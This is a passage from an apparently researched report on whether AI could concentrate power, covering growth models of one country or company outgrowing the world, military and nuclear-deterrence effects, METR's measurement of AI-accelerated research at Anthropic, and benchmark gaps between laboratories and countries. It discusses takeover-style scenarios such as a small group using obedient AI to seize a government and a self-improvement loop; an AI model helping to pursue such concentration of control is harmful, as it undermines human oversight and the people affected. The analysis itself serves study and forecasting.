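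The main model also assumes that AI can do every job a person can, with each AI worker between 1 and 16 times as productive as a human. The upper figure assumes that AI works around the clock, about 4 times a 40-hour week, and is 4 times as efficient as a human. If AI replaces people only partly, the income gap can be larger or smaller, depending on how much AI each bloc already uses. In the model, nobody loses control of an AI system, and the follower can't form an alliance or pool resources with other countries.

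### When the follower tries to stop the leader

Sytsma also tested responses the follower could make when the leader becomes five times richer. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on supply chains and new infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

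| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it disrupts several links in the cycle at once. Its failure against self-reinforcing technology is due in large part to how Sytsma defined denial. Medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50. The result shows that a small reduction can't stop a strong loop, but it leaves open whether a follower could achieve a larger reduction.

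Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early enough. Without such technology, force mattered a great deal. Strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while weak denial failed in most runs even at a fivefold gap. The simulations also assume that the follower can impose these measures and that the leader never retaliates. A country that depends on the leader's chips has little chance of cutting off the leader's supply.

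### One country outgrowing the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a leading country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Trade and alliances are central to the analysis. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In Davidson's simple version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so the larger of two separate economies grows faster and its lead widens.

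Suppose a leader produces 60% of world output and the remaining countries, trading among themselves, produce 40%. By the time the leader's economy has grown tenfold, the others' combined economy has grown 2.5-fold and the leader's share is 86%. When the leader's economy has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. If the leader instead started with 40%, the other countries would outgrow it.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would first need a large gain from AI. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Breaking off trade would be expensive because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a government might accept a temporary loss if it expected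 its economy to double at least once a year.

Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To stop the technology from spreading, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to restrict such sales. The most likely candidates are an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government.

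The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and describes a plan for "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports might make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries technology they can copy.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought Davidson was too worried about copying, because leaks and spying happen at a human pace and might be too slow to matter during an intelligence explosion. The commenter argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. That condition would be hard to meet for a small nation that imports its chips and raw materials.

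Growth would eventually flatten, and others could then catch up, but Davidson suggests a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined.

Davidson considers it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI would still need factories and machines. If it began with $1 trillion worth and this doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches human level, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. According to a later note, faster doubling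 is more plausible if the company's software has already gone through an intelligence explosion. The company would also have to keep its monopoly and fend off its government throughout.

### Organisations as the slow step

In Davidson's argument and Sytsma's model, better technology can raise output quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving fast but argue that the pace of social change will depend on people and organisations. For example, AI might find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and hospitals found a faster way to run them. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

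This directly challenges Sytsma's income equation, in which better technology immediately raises the output of every worker, human or AI. Slow organisations could weaken the link from technology to deployment (ρ), but in the equation the technology gap would still directly affect income. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a leader's advantage in AI would reach the economy slowly, giving followers more time.

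A government that could override regulators, or a company that built new factories instead of reorganising old ones, might put AI to work sooner than its rivals. Slow institutions also do less to restrain a self-improvement loop that runs on computers inside one laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced.

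### From a technical lead to military power

Advocates of a national AI race often treat wealth and military power as one prize. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* equates Aschenbrenner's phrase "decisive economic and military advantage" with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma distinguishes the two, arguing that a decisive economic advantage doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

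*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, describes several ways a lead in AI could become military power. Faster research could produce aircraft that are harder to detect, longer-lasting drone batteries, or ways to break an opponent's codes. AI might also work out secrets, including weapons designs, from public information.

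A modest lead in AI could bring little military advantage for a while and then suddenly a large one, because some military moves look good at first and turn out badly several steps later. If one side's AI can reliably plan ten steps ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps that close on the eighth step. The second side would still miss such a trap if its AI improved to seven steps, but would see it at eight.

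Armed forces still have to buy equipment, train people and change their plans to make use of AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on this process. A country with more compute might also take longer to redirect it in a crisis if private companies were using most of it.

Numbers can also make up for quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 superior jets, even though the jets can destroy nine enemy aircraft for each one they lose. The result matches Lanchester's square law, a First World War formula that calculates a force's strength by multiplying its quality by the square of its size. The jets score 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones 902,500 (950²). By this rule, having three times as many aircraft can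 offset a ninefold disadvantage in quality. A laboratory with the best AI but no factories would have trouble winning such a war, while a state that could mass-produce its designs would be much better placed.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to retaliate after a first strike. To escape that threat, the leader in AI would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons, prevent their launch, or intercept them after launch. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on ballistic-missile submarines, which make this especially hard because they are difficult to find.

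Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. More sensitive magnetic detectors might then reveal submarines that are hidden today. AI is showing some promise in the search for superconducting materials that could make such detectors practical, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

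Even good detection might not let an attacker destroy every submarine. Suppose a state has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all four is about 81%, so there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry dozens of nuclear warheads. Even at 99% for each submarine, the chance that at least one survives is about 4%. The attacker would also have to deal with missiles on land and couldn't rehearse the whole operation.

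The other side could respond by sending more submarines to sea or moving its land-based missiles more often. It might also prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, which would strengthen deterrence but make an accidental war more likely. The side ahead in AI would need to turn its discoveries into working sensors and weapons across whole oceans before these countermeasures took effect. A software lead of a few months gives little time for that unless AI also makes construction much faster.

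Pruet and colleagues leave open whether deterrence would survive, and they note that a state that expects to lose its deterrent may be tempted to strike first. No one has yet demonstrated a way for AI to remove a major power's ability to retaliate.

A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable against an invasion, but much less so against a rival that is only growing faster or claiming resources in space. It also offers no protection against a group that uses AI to take over its own country's government, and such a group would inherit any nuclear weapons that government had.

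## Measurements and interviews: how far AI development is automated

Sytsma's simulations and the growth models all depend on how much AI speeds up AI development, a figure the modellers mostly had to guess. In June 2026 Anthropic published internal data on its research, and from August to October it let METR staff examine much more. Progress at the company seems to have sped up, probably because of AI, but people there still set the direction.

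### Code and the people who direct it

AI has taken over coding more completely than any other step in AI development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the count misses some of Claude's work and the remainder includes files that other software generated.

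The typical engineer also added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times the code means for research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the working day on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and writing up results. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, if AI helps only with the code, the researcher's total output rises by

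8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The answer hardly changes if code can replace other work somewhat more or less easily than this model assumes. But the data don't fit a strict bottleneck, where every extra line of code needs a matching amount of human thought. With such a bottleneck, a researcher who could code instantly would at best double the time spent thinking, so code output could at most double. Either some of the extra code was useful without matching human work, or much of it had little value.

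Some of the extra code was probably worth little. In an early METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same task, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the researcher's gain falls to roughly twofold. People also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching a long experiment run. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, although others at METR disagree.

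Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI sped up the staff's work by only about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for engineering.

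People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI slowed them down by about 20%, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, and METR began a new experiment in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why its results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

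Without a good experiment, estimates of how far AI development is automated rely heavily on surveys. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Experiments, and deciding which ones to run

Claude can already outperform skilled researchers at some experiments when someone else sets the goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times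 faster.

In another test, Claude agents worked on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic compared the weak supervisor's performance with that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and scored solutions by how much of the gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

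To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared that suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

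These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, partly to check that the judge didn't just favour AI. The models won only about 20% of the time. If every research decision belonged to one of these two groups, researchers would have to choose badly in more than two-thirds of them for Claude to have the better record overall.

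*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. By that measure, the software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. The new tests included tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Kapoor and colleagues' view that AI does much better when a computer can check the answer.

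At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and can run a well-specified experiment. People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They also oversee the training of new models and review code, which has become a bottleneck, much as Amdahl's law would predict. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, according to a retrospective test. In the earlier table of research jobs, the company would fall somewhere between assisted and mostly automated.

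Anthropic argues that a lack of judgement may hold back progress less than it seems, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This matters for the concentration of control because a small group could then direct research that used to need a large staff.

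### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Faster coding helps a self-improvement loop only if the models themselves improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether they do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

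METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

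Outsiders could not see some of this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who followed only the public releases could have argued that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. Burtsev's model had suggested that rivals and governments would have this problem.

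METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI's contribution alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

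Progress also accelerated earlier, when AI could do much less of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason through problems step by step. Another new training method could in principle have had a similar effect in 2025. METR evidently had reasons for attributing most of that year's acceleration to AI, but the public version does not include them.

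METR also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

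The loss affects some conclusions more than others. The benchmark trend is public, so readers can argue about how to analyse it, but they have to rely on METR for how much of the trend is due to AI and whether anything will soon slow it down. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

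Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

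An earlier disagreement shows why outside access is valuable. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document from August 2026, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

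METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. From August until that filing, the public had only the company's own interpretation of a measurement very close to the threshold.

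### How much faster the researchers must be

If models are improving twice as fast, the people and AI systems improving them must be working more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The estimate has three steps:

1. Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. Since growth in compute did not speed up, algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration, so they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
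2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up may have risen to about 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. With a tenfold speed-up, each researcher would do ten days of work in one. That would be worth more than having ten times as many staff, because there would be no extra people to coordinate.

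Kwa uses a different conversion, in which overall progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, labour must speed up about 3.5 times to double the pace of progress, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 would already make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That happens to match Lifland and colleagues' figure for the part due to AI. METR's result therefore requires a tenfold speed-up only if Cotra's further steps are right. The staff's estimate of 12 is weak support for those steps, because people have judged their own gains so badly before.

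These multiples are easy to confuse because they describe different things.

| What has grown | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Output, as staff estimated it themselves | March 2026 | 4 |
| Researchers' output, inferred from lines of code | Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Speed of labour, as Redwood Research guessed it | With Mythos Preview | About 1.55 |
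| Speed of labour, inferred from model progress | Autumn 2026 | About 10 |
| Rate of improvement of the models | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 |

Forecasters quickly revised their predictions after METR's result. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, now all expect AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's separate extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. These forecasts rely on the assumption that progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to choosing problems and judging results, where METR found AI much weaker in its own tests.

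### What researchers expected

The people who build these systems were discussing full automation well before METR's visit. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

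Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers learn early what their models can do, but companies also attract people who already believe in AI's potential, and several interviewees noted that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they usually expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Anthropic's later data show much the same division.

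Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The most common reason given for secrecy was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten interviewees cited limited compute as a reason, and one suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Ten gave companies' need for revenue and investors as a reason for release. Seven thought a government might intervene, and one predicted that "the FBI would raid them".

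Concentration of power came up in six transcripts. Interviewees worried that whoever automated AI research first could advance too fast for anyone else to catch up, and one former employee of a frontier company thought the winner might control the future of AI permanently. The abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but the counts don't really support this, because 18 interviewees worried that automation would amplify every other AI risk and 17 that society would not adapt in time.

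The sample was also small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Seven interviewees came from a search for authors who had written about these topics. A single researcher developed the categories for the transcripts, and an AI system sorted the answers to several questions. The study is useful for its arguments, especially about why companies might keep their best models to themselves, but it can't show how common any view is among AI researchers. It also predates most of the acceleration that METR measured.

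### Faster than before, or faster than rivals

METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show whether Anthropic is gaining on its rivals. For example, a laboratory that doubled its pace from 8 to 16 points a year on some index would start gaining on a rival that steadily gains 12, but would still lose ground to one that gains 20.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Either way, the lower figure is a reason not to treat 1.9 as a measure of how fast Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers.

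Rivals are automating their research too. Field and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on plans to build automated researchers. If AI speeds up research by the same factor at every laboratory, a lead measured in months need not grow. Rivals can also use many of the coding tools that a leader sells.

Competitors can't use Anthropic's unreleased models or the methods it keeps secret. Anthropic's reason for the redactions implies that it knows things that would help competitors, which is some evidence of an advantage but doesn't show how large the advantage is. Whether a lead widens also depends on how fast followers copy the leader, which METR did not measure.

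## Measurements of the gaps between laboratories and between countries

On public benchmarks, the two leading American laboratories were almost level in November 2026, and most estimates from that year put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind. These figures come from released models. A self-improvement loop would run on in-house models, so the gap between those matters most, and outsiders have to infer it.

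### Turning points into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models released years apart on one scale. No single benchmark can do this, because newer models eventually get nearly everything right. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number", so analysts convert differences in score into time, using the rate at which the best available score rises. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

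Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported, and the previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The conversion is

5 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.36 years, or about four months

The length of a lead in months depends on the pace of progress as much as on the scores. A five-point lead would be ten months at 6 points a year and about two months at 28 points a year. A follower seven months behind trails by 3.5 points at the old pace and by about 8 at the new one.

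Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it, ending Fable's four-month lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, also described the two as matched on Epoch's index, but with Astra three points behind on a separate ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI could not have trained a model in eight days, so it must already have had most of GPT-6.2 Astra in-house when Fable was released. The four-month figure compared one company's newest product with another's older one.

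Small differences in score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not reflect real differences in capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's statistical method for calculating the probability that one model is better than another. By this method, GPT-6 Astra had a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The index is also a poor guide to some kinds of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

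Because laboratories release models every few weeks or months, a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the lag: count from the frontier model that scored just below the follower, count from the one that scored just above, or compare the follower with a smooth line drawn through the frontier. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with a score of 152.7. The frontier had reached 150.5 on 7 October 2025 and 153.4 on 18 November, so GLM-5.2 was about eight months behind by the first method and seven by the second. It also scored 8.6 points below the leading model at the time, which is a little over seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

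Epoch AI has also tracked how long each leading model held first place. GPT-4 held it for 352 days, while the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, which held it for another 98 days.

### Models the public hasn't seen

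The lead inside the laboratories differs from the public one whenever companies hold models back for different lengths of time:

true lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

A leader's lead in public releases equals its true lead only if it and its rival hold their models back for the same length of time. If the leader's public releases are four months ahead, and it holds models back for five months while its rival holds them back for one, its true lead is eight months. If the delays are reversed, the two are level.

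Outsiders can occasionally put a lower limit on the delay between internal use and general release. Anthropic's research staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview when the company polled them in March 2026, and Anthropic first offered a model of that class for general use on 9 June, more than two months later. Nobody has published a comparable figure for every major developer, so the formula cannot yet be used to calculate the true lead between any two laboratories.

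A restricted model isn't always stronger than a public one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, so it would be a mistake to count Mythos as a secret lead over Fable.

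Chinese developers often publish their weights, and a company that promptly releases its best work holds little back. Public scores therefore probably understate the American lead over China more than they misstate the lead of one American laboratory over another.

### Companies and countries compared

The table compares companies at a single date, using scores from Epoch AI's mid-June 2026 data. The last column converts each gap in points into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

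| Company | Best-scoring listed model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

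The range among the American companies was wider than the gap between the two countries. Two American companies were nearly tied, while xAI was further behind than any of the four Chinese companies. Those four were within about three months of one another. The order of adjacent companies in the table means little, because each score could be off by several points and some companies were between releases.

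In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found in its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release, but still behind the American frontier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

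| Comparison | Period | How the gap is measured | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China behind the US (Epoch AI) | From 2023 | Epoch index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | CAISI's own set of benchmarks | About 8 |
| Open weights behind closed (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch index | 3 on average |
| Open weights behind closed (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | Time since the best model was not significantly better | 4 on average |
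| Open weights behind closed (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | Time since the best model had a lower score | 6 on average |

The last two rows use the same models and scores. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date at which it could plausibly have matched the frontier. It counted a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data, a lenient threshold that makes the gap look smaller. Requiring a higher score adds two months to the gap. The average gap over the period was 8 points, or nearly seven months at the usual pace. Epoch AI thinks even this may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. A plausible reason is that their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests.

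Some sources report much smaller gaps, expressed as percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%. A percentage difference in benchmark scores is not a percentage difference in ability, because the zero point of such a scale is usually arbitrary. On the Epoch index, GLM-5.2 scored only about 5% below the leader, but this corresponded to a lag of seven months.

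### Who has the chips

| Group | Share of AI compute | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Where chips have ended up since 2022 |
| China | About 10% | The same, including chips made in China |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Ownership at the end of 2025 |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Ownership at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and the last from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The five American companies' share had risen from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google is unusual in that it owns chips, trains frontier models and rents compute to a competitor.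 The public data do not show how much of any company's compute goes to AI research, which is an input to the growth models.

China's total is particularly uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China and would raise the 5% in the table to 7 or 8%. It also implies a national total of around two million H100 equivalents, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China could have obtained, and a companion article estimates the total from what Chinese models need.

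### How followers catch up

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and other routes. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Imagine that the United States paused with an 8-point lead and also closed every one of those routes. If Chinese developers could gain 8 points a year from their own work, the lead would last one year. At 4 points a year it would last two. Nobody has measured the real split.

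Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

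Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported different views of how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had already defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. All of these people had an interest in the answer. To measure the effect, an outsider would need to compare models trained with and without the American outputs, and no company has published such a comparison at frontier scale. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its effect may be large and American companies could do something about it.

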